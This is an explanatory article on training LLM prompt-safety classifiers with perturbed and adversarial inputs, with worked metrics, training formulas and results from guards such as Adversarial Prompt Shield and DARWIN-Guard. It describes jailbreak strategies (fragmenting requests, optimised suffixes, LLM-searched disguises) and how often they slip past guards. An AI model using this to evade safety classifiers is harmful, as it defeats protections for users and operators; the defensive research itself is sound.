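# Training prompt-safety classifiers on perturbed inputs, and whether it helps on out-of-distribution queries

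## What is a prompt-safety classifier, and when is a query out-of-distribution?

A prompt-safety classifier, or guard, is a model that reads a request addressed to a large language model (LLM) and estimates whether the request is harmful. Companies that build products on LLMs run a guard alongside the main model because users keep finding phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get the main model to give harmful answers despite its training to refuse. Many guards, too, catch a harmful request in its plain form but miss it when it is reworded. Developers have therefore adopted perturbed training, in which they deliberately alter training prompts, keep the correct labels, and train the guard on the altered copies as well. They hope the guard will then also do better on queries unlike its training data. Whether it does is hard to test, because "unlike its training data" can mean several things and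 the usual scores can hide a large failure.

### Where the guard sits and what it returns

In the simplest arrangement, the guard sits between the user and the LLM. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes it as a function that labels content "allow" or "block"; on "block", the user gets a stock refusal. Some guards check the prompt before the LLM starts, some check the LLM's internal activations as it runs, and some check the finished answer. Checking the prompt first saves time because the system can stop before it generates anything. In the survey's measurements, the same guard model also added less delay when it checked prompts than when it checked answers. But a prompt guard has to decide from the request alone. Other guards read more than the request. The comparison in *UniGuard* (2026) includes one model that reads AI agents' action logs and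 two that look for policy violations.

A jailbreak has to get past both the guard and the LLM, so a cautious LLM can keep the rate of harmful answers low even when the guard is useless. Wang and colleagues put a filter that blocks improbable-looking text in front of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over nine attacks, the filter let 95.8% of the attempts through, but only 23.9% ended in a harmful answer, compared with 23.7% without the filter. The share of harmful prompts that a guard flags is therefore a better measure of the guard than the rate of harmful answers.

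### From score to verdict

A guard computes a number before it gives a verdict. Many LLM-based guards reply with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) sets out the arithmetic behind that reply. The model gives each of the two words a raw score, or logit, $z$, and converts the pair into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

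It flags the prompt when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. Rearranging gives an equivalent condition on the logits:

$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the right-hand side is zero, so the decision boundary (the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold) consists of the prompts whose two logits are equal. At $\tau = 0.9$ the "unsafe" logit has to exceed the other by about 2.2. If a prompt is close to the boundary, changing one word may shift the logits enough to flip the classification.

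An operator can move the boundary without any training by changing the threshold. Developers usually leave it at 0.5, which is often a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for South-East Asian languages, found that two well-known guards did best at around 0.1. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and cuts at 20, 40 or 60 depending on how strict the operator wants to be, while *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, ranging from 10% to 87% for prompts in one configuration. Changing the threshold only works if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the operator tolerated false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the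 guard caught only about a tenth as many harmful prompts as before. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such prompts are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that some of the strongest classifiers gave less reliable probabilities.

Lowering the threshold flags more prompts, both harmful and harmless, without changing their scores, whereas training changes the scores. A higher catch rate after training on perturbed inputs therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a lower threshold could also have raised the catch rate.

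### Small encoders and large language models

*Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with pioneering the LLM-based guard, now the dominant kind. Meta fine-tuned an LLM with billions of parameters on labelled examples to write its verdict as text. An encoder guard is much smaller, usually with a few hundred million parameters. It processes the whole prompt in a single pass, representing each word in terms of the words before and after it, and a small layer on top turns the result into a score.

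A small encoder can be nearly as accurate as a much larger LLM-based guard. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters with six LLM-based guards of 7 to 27 billion. Over five sets of prompts, the encoder averaged an F1 of 87.7, against 89.4 for the best of the large guards and 69.6 for the largest. On short inputs it answered in 26 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter guard took 426. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which makes the encoder, but others also find a large gap in speed. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.6 milliseconds for a 150-million-parameter encoder and 718 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Times from different papers are not directly comparable, since *RealGuard* (2026) lists the same Llama Guard 4 at 62 milliseconds.

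Small guards have weaknesses. Jeon and colleagues trained encoders that read a question together with its answer. When an attacker had split a request into innocent-looking pieces, the 150-million-parameter encoder missed 50.6% of the harmful cases, while a 400-million-parameter version missed 11.6%. Guo, Bian and colleagues at Apple (2025) also report, in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, that compact models often struggle with context and unfamiliar domains. They designed their system, ADRAG, to get large-model accuracy from encoders with 395 and 149 million parameters, and perturbed training is one of its main components.

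### Four changes under one name

A query is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a source, style, topic or attack type that the training data lack. Researchers use the term for at least four different changes, and a guard may handle one but fail on another. For example, suppose a school's homework assistant has a guard that must flag any request to do a pupil's essay. The guard's training data contain lines like "Write my essay on Macbeth."

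| Shift | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | Spelling, spacing, word order | "Wriet my esay on Macbth." |
| Rewording | Phrasing, style or framing, with the same meaning | "I owe my teacher 800 words on Macbeth by Friday. Could you produce them?" |
| New attack strategy | The method of hiding the request | Asking for a thesis, then three arguments, then quotations, then "now join these up" |
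| New dataset or harm category | Where the queries come from, or what counts as harm | "Write a sick note and sign it as my mother." |

Surface noise is the easiest to produce in bulk because a program can swap letters with little risk of changing the correct label. Guo and colleagues include such edits among their perturbations.

Rewording is harder to study, since someone has to check that the meaning survived. The nearest thing to a measurement here comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, who ran ten guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones, about half of them framed as research or business requests. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones. Another guard, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, showed a gap of only 6.5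 points. The drop for Qwen3Guard is too large to be a sampling accident, but rewording need not account for all of it. The new prompts were not rewordings of the old ones, so the subject changed along with the phrasing. All but ten of them were harmful, which makes accuracy on that set nearly the same thing as the share of harmful prompts caught, while the public collections held many more harmless prompts. Young also suspects that the guards had met some of the public prompts in training. (The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts, a hundred more than its stated total.)

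The evidence is cleaner for attack strategies, because Wang and colleagues started several attacks from the same 100 harmful instructions. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people. It flagged only 6% of the prompts from TAP, in which a second LLM searches for a phrasing that works, and 6% of those from DrAttack, which breaks a request into fragments. WildGuard, an LLM-based guard with 7 billion parameters, flagged 100% of the LLM-Fuzzer prompts, 94% of the TAP prompts and 50% of the DrAttack prompts. A guard's success against one attack is therefore weak evidence about its success against another, even when the underlying requests are the same. The comparison does not show which of these attacks either guard was trained on.

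A new dataset usually differs in several ways at once, including its topics, formatting and annotators. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that classifiers that scored almost perfectly on fresh samples from familiar datasets did clearly worse on a dataset they had never seen. He cautions that even this test does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. A new category of harm is a different problem. The school's guard can't learn from altered essay requests, however many it is trained on, that forged sick notes are also forbidden, unless it has already learned a broader concept of cheating. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of harm. They conclude that different kinds of threat need different decision boundaries and that a single model has trouble fitting them all.

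### Counting the misses

Suppose the guard receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 27 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, is 27/900, or 3%. False positives hurt users by blocking harmless requests. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone asking a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", which a guard may block if it doesn't recognize the song title.

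Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, here 90/117, or 77%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean), and in terms of counts it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the harmful prompts flagged, $FP$ the harmless prompts flagged and $FN$ the harmful prompts missed. That gives 180/217, or 0.829. One can compute the same score for the harmless class by treating "harmless" as the thing to detect, which gives 1,746/1,783, or 0.979. Weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to class size: 0.1 × 0.829 + 0.9 × 0.979, or about 0.964.

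Now the senders of the harmful prompts reword them, and the guard flags only 60. Nothing changes for the harmless prompts.

| | Original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 3% |
| F1, harmful class | 0.829 | 0.642 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.964 | 0.931 |
| Macro F1 (plain average of the two) | 0.904 | 0.802 |

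The guard now misses four times as many harmful prompts as before, but weighted F1 has fallen by only about 0.03 because nine tenths of its weight is on the harmless class, where performance barely changed. A guard that never flagged anything would still score 0.853 on these prompts. Weighted F1 also depends heavily on the share of harmful prompts. If half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, the same fall in recall at the same false-positive rate would lower it from 0.935 to 0.777. Guo and colleagues and *RealGuard* report weighted F1, while Zaratiana and colleagues report macro F1, so their figures are not directly comparable.

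The last common measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. After the rewording, only the 40 × 27 = 1,080 pairs of a missed harmful prompt and a flagged harmless one are certain to be in the wrong order. AUC could therefore be as high as 0.988 even though the guard misses 40% of the harmful prompts. This would happen if the rewording pushed the scores of those 40 prompts just below the threshold but left them above the scores of all the harmless prompts the guard lets through. Adjusting the threshold would then help more than retraining the guard.

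### The claim under examination

Guo and colleagues write that ADRAG's larger model trains on perturbed inputs "to learn robust decision boundaries over diverse and complex user queries". The perturbations include typing errors, shuffled words and misleading reference examples. Their out-of-distribution tests use eight datasets from which the model saw no examples in training. The claim is therefore that training on altered inputs helps with unfamiliar datasets, which are a different kind of shift, and other developers who train on altered prompts rely on a similar inference. If the claim is right, this training moves the decision boundary so that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the guard still catches harmful queries unlike any in its training data.

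## How is a guard trained on perturbed prompts?

Training moves a guard's decision boundary by adjusting its weights, the numbers in the model that determine its scores. The weights are changed step by step to reduce a loss, which is large when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a harmful prompt equals $-\ln p_{\text{unsafe}}$. This is 0.11 when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the original prompts. Perturbed training also counts the loss on altered copies, so the developer has to decide which alterations to allow and how hard to search for those that raise the loss.

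### The min-max objective

The strictest answer is to train on the worst alteration allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into one formula for image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is an input written as a list of numbers, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ can be any change whose size, $\|\delta\|$, is at most $\rho$. The inner maximization finds the change that raises the loss most for each example, as an attacker would. The outer minimization picks the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

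If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no allowed perturbation can flip its predicted label. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the allowed set. The set is easy to choose for images, since a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. It is harder to choose for text, because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to a sentence. For example, a rewording can change nearly every word of a prompt and still ask for the same thing.

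Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following the gradient to increase the loss in small steps. When they restarted this search from 100,000 random points around an image, it reached similar loss values each time, which suggests that other attackers who rely on gradients would not do much better. They also found that robust classifiers need much larger networks than classifiers that only have to be accurate on unperturbed inputs, because the decision boundary has to separate the perturbed copies as well as the originals. This could be a problem for small encoder guards.

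### One training step in embedding space

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings, unlike words, can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to bring the method from images to text. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, set out a later version with several search steps:

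1. Convert the prompt to embeddings $s$ and draw a small random $\delta$.
2. Compute the loss at $s+\delta$ and its gradient $g$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate of $\delta$ changes.
3. Step uphill: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \mu g$, where $\mu$ sets the length of the step.
4. Project: if $\|\delta\|$ now exceeds $\rho$, shrink $\delta$ back to size $\rho$. Repeat from the second step a few times (three, in their experiments).
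5. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss on the original and the perturbed copy together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta, s, y) + L(\theta, s+\delta, y)\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the weight update. The next step repeats the search from scratch, because the updated guard has different weak points.

A toy guard takes only two numbers as input, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and computes $z = 3s_1 + 4s_2 - 1.2$, where $z$ is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" one, and $p_{\text{unsafe}} = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A harmful prompt at $s = (0.4, 0.5)$ gets $z = 2$ and a probability of 0.88. With $\rho = 0.5$, the worst perturbation is $(-0.3, -0.4)$, which points directly against the weights. It lowers $z$ to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so the guard misses the perturbed prompt at the usual threshold of 0.5. One weight update with $\eta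 = 0.5$ gives roughly $z = 3.05s_1 + 4.06s_2 - 0.83$. This raises the probability to 0.92 for the original prompt and 0.47 for the perturbed copy.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the constant, which moved from −1.2 to −0.83. The constant is part of every prompt's score, so harmless prompts also score higher, as if the operator had lowered the threshold. If the developer perturbed only harmful prompts, the toy guard would drift towards flagging everything. Training on perturbed harmless prompts as well pushes the constant back down, and the guard can then improve only by changing how it weighs its inputs.

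Random noise of the same size is a weak substitute for the search, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear score in $D$ dimensions, random noise typically moves the score about $1/\sqrt{D}$ as much as the worst perturbation does. A 100-word text with 256 numbers per word has 25,600 dimensions, so random noise moves the score about 1/160 as much. Miyato and colleagues compared the two methods on classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Every version with searched perturbations beat every version with random ones, and the best cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, since the model could otherwise have made the perturbations negligible by learning very large embeddings.

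But they proposed the method purely as a regulariser, a way to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They did not offer it as a defence, because the perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any words and a user can only type words. *FreeLB* (2019), which applies a similar method to larger models for the same purpose, reports better scores on general language tests, though training took significantly more computation. Embedding-space training might therefore improve a guard's accuracy on new queries without stopping anyone who deliberately rewords a request.

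### Why text makes the search hard

To train against changes that users can actually make, the developer has to search over real text. This is difficult because there is no small step from one word to another and there are too many combinations to try them all. Altinisik and colleagues note that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ possible substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. A twenty-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion.

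Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut for classifiers that read text character by character. They used the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise if token $\tilde v$ replaced token $v$ at position $t$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,\tilde v}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,v}}$$

Here $x_{t,v}$ is 1 if token $v$ stands at position $t$ and 0 otherwise. Testing each swap exactly would take a separate run of the model, but a single backward pass yields estimates for all of them (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). A search procedure then combines several promising swaps. The method made adversarial training on text computationally practical, and Ebrahimi and colleagues report that this training made their classifier more robust. The estimates are approximate because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing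 a whole token is a large one. They also don't measure whether the new text still means the same thing.

In generated rewording, a second language model writes new versions of a prompt, the guard scores them, and the training program keeps the ones the guard gets wrong. This method doesn't use the gradient and can produce phrasings far from the original, but every attempt requires a call to both models.

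### Fixed copies or a search against the current guard

In fixed augmentation, a developer makes all the altered copies before training starts. WildGuard is an example, since *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes WildGuard's training set as already containing adversarial examples. Adversarial training instead searches for new perturbations against the current model throughout training. Fixed augmentation takes less compute and lets the developer inspect the data beforehand, but the copies may stop being difficult once the guard has learned them.

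Altinisik and colleagues also used film reviews to compare the options on BERT, an encoder. They fine-tuned it on reviews from either IMDB or MR, a smaller collection. They attacked it with four word-substitution methods and measured its accuracy on Yelp reviews, which it had not seen in training.

| Training method | Fine-tuning time, IMDB | Attacks that succeeded, IMDB | Yelp accuracy after IMDB | Yelp accuracy after MR |
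|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 79 min | 63.8% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Fixed: a model refills masked words | 113 min | 61.0% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Fixed: translation into another language and back | 211 min | 41.6% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| Search: word swaps | 1,600 min | 59.5% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Search: embeddings, cross-entropy | 158 min | 66.2% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Search: embeddings, consistency term | 163 min | 71.4% | 92.1% | 81.8% |

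Training on the searched word swaps took about twenty times as long as ordinary training. It made the model somewhat harder to attack but less accurate on Yelp. Two other word-swap methods resisted attacks better but also lost accuracy on Yelp. Embedding perturbations with cross-entropy slightly improved accuracy on Yelp but did not make the IMDB model harder to attack. In these tests, robustness to edits and accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset did not rise together, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

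Back-translation, which rewords the text, improved both measures on IMDB without any search. It helped less on MR, where it cut successful attacks from 62.0% to 56.5%. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the difference to IMDB's longer texts, which leave more room for varied translations. Gains on Yelp were at most about one percentage point. None of these experiments used safety prompts.

### Adding a consistency term

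The last row of the table uses a different loss. Cross-entropy on a perturbed copy asks for the correct label. A consistency term asks instead that the guard give the copy the same probabilities as the original:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate, while $\lambda$ sets the weight of the mismatch. Since the second term needs no label, Miyato and colleagues could also apply it to unlabelled text. Developers can apply the same idea to paraphrases instead of embedding noise. However, the term penalises disagreement between the two predictions even when the original prediction is wrong, so if the guard passes a harmful prompt, the term pushes it towards passing the reworded copy as well.

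A consistency term can also replace a slow search. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating logical form from content, compared the FreeLB search with a KL consistency term on a small model, and both versions scored 57.53. The team dropped the search when they moved to a larger model because it multiplied the training time.

### When an edit changes the correct label

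All of these methods that use labels assume that the original prompt's label is still correct after the prompt is altered. Suppose the school's homework guard has to flag "Write my essay on Macbeth", and a program swaps one word to give "Rate my essay on Macbeth". The new request is harmless, so if it keeps the label "harmful", the guard learns to block pupils who want feedback. If a harmless prompt becomes harmful when rewritten but keeps the label "harmless", the guard learns to let violations through.

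Altinisik and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why word swaps lowered accuracy in their experiments. Swap methods quickly substitute nearby words, which does not always preserve the sentence's meaning. Back-translation and refilling masked words use the whole sentence, and neither lowered accuracy as much.

Searching for prompts that fool the guard makes mislabelled examples more common. Suppose a program writes 1,000 disguised versions of harmful prompts, and 20 of them are no longer harmful but are still labelled as harmful. The guard correctly passes those 20 and misses a tenth of the other 980, which is 98. All 118 count as successes for the search, and 17% of them are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the full 1,000. If the guard improves until it misses only 20 of the harmful prompts, half of the successes are mislabelled, so checking labels matters more as the guard gets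 better.

One precaution is to allow only edits that are unlikely to change the meaning, such as typos, synonyms from a list, or meaningless text added at the end. Another is to have a second model compare each altered prompt with the original. The two guards below use one approach each.

### Adversarial Prompt Shield: cheap noise

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) of the University of California, Irvine, describe a guard called Adversarial Prompt Shield in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*. They built it to resist an attack that appends an apparently meaningless string, which a program has optimised to make a language model comply. Generating enough of these strings for training would have taken too much computation, so they used random ones. They started from DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, and trained it on Wikipedia comments, adversarial dialogues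 and attempts by Anthropic's testers to provoke harmful answers. Despite the guard's name, they used fixed augmentation, adding copies of these texts with random suffixes of ten words, or of ten or twenty words and punctuation marks. Both safe and unsafe texts got suffixes, so a suffix gave no clue to the label.

Training on random words made a large difference on familiar data. Without it, the model's average F1 for the unsafe class across seven test sets fell from 77.1 on clean text to 52.6 when random words were added after each text. The version trained on random words scored 75.2 and 74.2. An older classifier with 311 million parameters fell from 72.3 to 39.6, while OpenAI's moderation service scored close to 39 on both.

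Kim and colleagues used one of the seven sets, AdvBench, only for testing, so its 520 harmful requests show how noise training affected results on an unfamiliar dataset. AdvBench has no harmless requests, so false positives are impossible and recall equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$. The last column below gives the share of optimised attacks that got past both the guard and each of three language models, Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco.

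| Suffixes in training | Recall, plain requests | Recall, ten random words added | Optimised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 64% | 67%, 52%, 44% |
| 10 words | 70% | 63% | 61%, 44%, 33% |
| 10 words and punctuation marks | 62% | 55% | 49%, 39%, 26% |
| 20 words and punctuation marks | 66% | 65% | 40%, 28%, 25% |

Without any guard, the optimised attacks succeeded 91%, 89% and 61% of the time. Noise training helped against them even though it included no optimised strings, and it helped most when the random suffixes resembled those strings in length and punctuation. But on plain requests from the same unfamiliar dataset, recall fell by 16 to 24 percentage points. When random words were added to the requests, the noise-trained guards caught at most about one percentage point more than the ordinary guard.

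In *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024), a guard trained on random suffixes let through at most 1.9% of optimised attacks. A guard trained on "pseudo-attack" suffixes, which the researchers made by running one round of the optimisation instead of hundreds, let none through. On Vicuna, generating a pseudo-attack suffix took 1.75 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for a fully optimised one.

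Two changes to the experiment account for at least some of the improvement. Kim and colleagues included AdvBench requests in the training data, so the guard had already seen that kind of request, though not with the optimised suffixes. They also changed the definition of a successful attack. The first version counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, while the second used a trained model to classify answers as harmful or not. That change alone probably explains why the rate for Vicuna with no guard was 25% rather than 91%. The pseudo-attack guard could also have learned to flag its special suffixes regardless of the request, because only AdvBench requests got them and all of those are harmful. A test on harmless requests with optimised suffixes would show whether it did, but the reported attack tests used only harmful requests.

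### DARWIN-Guard: searching for disguises

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks on the guard while training it. Training starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an 8-billion-parameter LLM guard. An attacking system keeps a pool of general methods for disguising a request, which grows from 50 to 200 during training. The attacker tries methods alone or in combination and favours sequences that have worked before.

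For each source prompt, the attacker makes up to 20 attempts. It stops at the first disguised version that the guard misclassifies, or keeps the last attempt if none succeeds. This only roughly approximates the inner maximum, because the attacker accepts any mistake instead of searching for the worst one. The disguised version must also keep the prompt's meaning, and this requirement replaces the distance limit $\rho$.

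A second language model, Gemma-4-31B, then compares each disguised prompt with its source. It discards the disguised version if the task has changed, become vague or acquired a new goal, or if the correct label has changed. Prompts that pass keep their source's label, whatever the guard predicted. Qi and colleagues do not report how often this filter is wrong, which matters because a search concentrates mislabelled examples.

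The guard trains on the disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$ together:

$$L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda_{\text{raw}}\, L(\theta, x, y)$$

with $\lambda_{\text{raw}} = 1$ and cross-entropy for both terms. There are 20 rounds of 500 examples. Each round has 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones and the originals of all 250, so nine tenths of the training examples are harmless. The harmful prompts come from WildJailbreak and the harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse too much.

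Average recall over nine sets of harmful prompts rose from 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard to 95.0%. The best competing guard, YuFeng-XGuard, reached 89.0%, and Llama Guard 3 reached 69.5%. About two fifths of the improvement over Qwen3Guard came from one set, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. Recall on JailbreakHub rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

DARWIN-Guard let through nearly all prompts in six sets of ordinary questions, such as school mathematics. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a harder test. DARWIN-Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of these prompts in XSTest and 20% in JBB-Behaviors, compared with 6% and 41% for YuFeng-XGuard. Training on OR-Bench, which has the same purpose as these two tests, probably helped.

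Qi and colleagues also trained versions without the harmless disguises, and these showed the toy example's problem at full scale. The table gives false-positive rates on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, and on JBB-Behaviors.

| Harmless prompts in training | PIQA | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and disguised versions | 1.2% | 20% |
| Originals only | 18.5% | 41% |
| None | 41.8% | 75% |

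Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions, so measuring only recall would have made the guard that blocked two fifths of everyday questions look like an improvement.

Searching produced higher recall than fixed augmentation. With the same number of examples, a guard trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts from the final attacker averaged 89.6% recall, 5.4 points below DARWIN-Guard. When the attacker searched against the current guard but its pool of methods stayed fixed, recall was 90.3% with 100 methods and 92.5% with 200. The fixed set of prompts therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain over Qwen3Guard, and the search and the growing pool added the rest. These comparisons don't include corresponding false-positive rates, so here too some of the difference could come from a guard flagging more prompts, harmful or not.

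To test the guard on new attack strategies, Qi and colleagues held back 30 disguise methods that worked by different mechanisms from those in training, and applied them to 100 AdvBench requests that were also absent from training. The guard saved when the attacker's pool had 50 methods missed 54% of the resulting prompts. The final guard missed 26%, while a guard trained throughout on the same 50 methods missed 49%. Training on a wider variety of disguises seems to have helped the guard catch unfamiliar ones. But these test prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker that can adapt does better. When the pool had grown to 150 methods, the attacker got 84% of its requests past the guard saved at 50 methods.

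## Why might robustness to small changes extend to new queries?

DARWIN-Guard caught some disguises that its training never included. One possible explanation comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics for finding decisions that still work when the data come from a somewhat different source than expected. If every query in a new dataset is close to a prompt in the old one, the new dataset amounts to the old one with each prompt moved a little. A guard that still classifies prompts correctly after all such moves should then classify the new dataset correctly too.

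### From single prompts to whole datasets

Making this precise requires a distance between datasets. Suppose someone pairs each new query with a training prompt that has the same label, using each training prompt once and keeping the pairs as close as possible. The Wasserstein-infinity distance, $W_\infty$, is the largest gap within any pair under the best such pairing. The ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution $\hat P$ therefore contains every distribution $Q$ that one can reach by moving each input at most $\rho$. Over this ball,

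$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the average loss on the worst new dataset in the ball, and min-max training is meant to reduce the right-hand side.

No dataset in the ball can have a higher loss than the right-hand side, because each of its queries is within $\rho$ of a training prompt and so has at most that prompt's worst-case loss. Moving every training prompt to the point within $\rho$ where its loss is highest gives a dataset whose loss equals the right-hand side. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the result for general distributions and credits Gao and colleagues (2017) with first finding it for discrete distributions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gives the version for classifiers.

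The choice of distance matters because some measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, work well only when the new data contain the same inputs in different proportions. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over inputs missing from the training data. A guard's developer cares about these inputs.

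Applying the equality to harmful prompts alone limits the share of them that the guard can miss. At a threshold of 0.5, a missed harmful prompt has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the average worst-case loss on harmful training prompts is 0.1, the guard misses at most 0.1/0.69, or 14%, of the harmful queries in any new dataset within the ball. Averaging over both classes would give a much weaker result, because if only a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the guard could miss all of them and still meet a 14% limit on total errors.

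### From the theorem to a trained guard

The equality assumes that the developer knows the worst-case loss. The gradient search only approximates it, so the measured loss may be too low. Sinha and colleagues deal with this by charging the attacker a price instead of setting a hard limit. For each input they compute

$$\phi_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, usually the squared distance, and $\gamma$ is the price per unit of cost. For any $\gamma \ge 0$, the average loss on a new dataset whose average moving cost is at most $\rho$ cannot exceed $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the search has a single peak, and climbing the gradient finds it.

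However, a high penalty on perturbations keeps them small, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. Their method also needs a smooth network. For networks built from ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, they show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

A second difficulty is that the training set is only a sample. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, bound the gap between the loss on the training examples and the worst loss on any distribution within $\rho$ of the one that produced them. With probability at least $1-q$, this gap is at most

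$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/\rho^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average of the largest change in loss that perturbations of size up to $2\rho$ can cause, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of coordinates in an input, $D$ is the greatest distance between two inputs and $n$ is the number of training examples. A more robust model has a smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore a smaller bound.

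The other term is far too large to be useful for text. For the 100-word text in the earlier example, $d$ is 25,600. If the inputs are scaled so that $D=1$ and $\rho$ is a generous 0.5, the exponent is 9, and the term falls below $M$ only with more than $10^{42}$ training prompts. A smaller $\rho$ requires even more prompts, while a larger one increases $\epsilon$. The theorem gives a reason to expect robustness to help, but we can't use it to predict how much.

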